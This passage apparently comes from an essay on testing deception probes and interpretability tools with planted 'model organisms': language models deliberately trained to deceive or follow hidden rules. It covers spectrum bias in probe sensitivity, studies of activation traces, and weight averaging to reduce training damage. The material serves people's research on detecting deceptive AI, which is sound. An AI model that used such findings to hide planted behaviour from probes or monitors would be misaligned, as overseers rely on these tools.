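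Even when every label is right, the planted cases may differ from the ones that matter. Medical researchers call a related problem *spectrum bias*. A cancer test looks more accurate in a study that compares patients with large tumours to healthy volunteers than in a clinic, where tumours are often small and many people without cancer have similar symptoms.

Suppose a probe catches 98% of blatant deception and 60% of subtle deception. If nine in ten planted cases are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 94%. If three in ten cases are blatant in ordinary use, its sensitivity there is 71%. Corrections for a faulty reference standard can't fix this difference, because the reference labels are correct. Researchers could reweight the results if they knew the mix of cases in ordinary use, but not for kinds of deception that are missing from the planted set.

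*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives direct evidence that planted behaviours can be too easy to find. It compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. Even on unrelated text, the differences in activations revealed what the training had been about. The study calls these signals "artificially strong" compared with those from realistic training on varied data.

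Planting can also make a method look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities, lowering their chat benchmark scores to an average of 85.7% of the original model's. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method and tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. The *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, it also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool's failure on a damaged model is therefore weak evidence against the tool, although these results don't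 prove that the damage caused the failures, since training can change several things at once.

The two studies give different advice about making planted models more realistic. The earlier one recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the behaviour. Wang and colleagues warn against adding chat data indiscriminately, because some models trained that way became worse at conversation and their reasoning looked less natural. They suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

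new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 1 the model keeps all of the planted behaviour and all of the damage, and with q = 0 it has neither. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour with less damage. This makes the planted model more like the original, but the original may still poorly represent a model that developed the same behaviour on its own.
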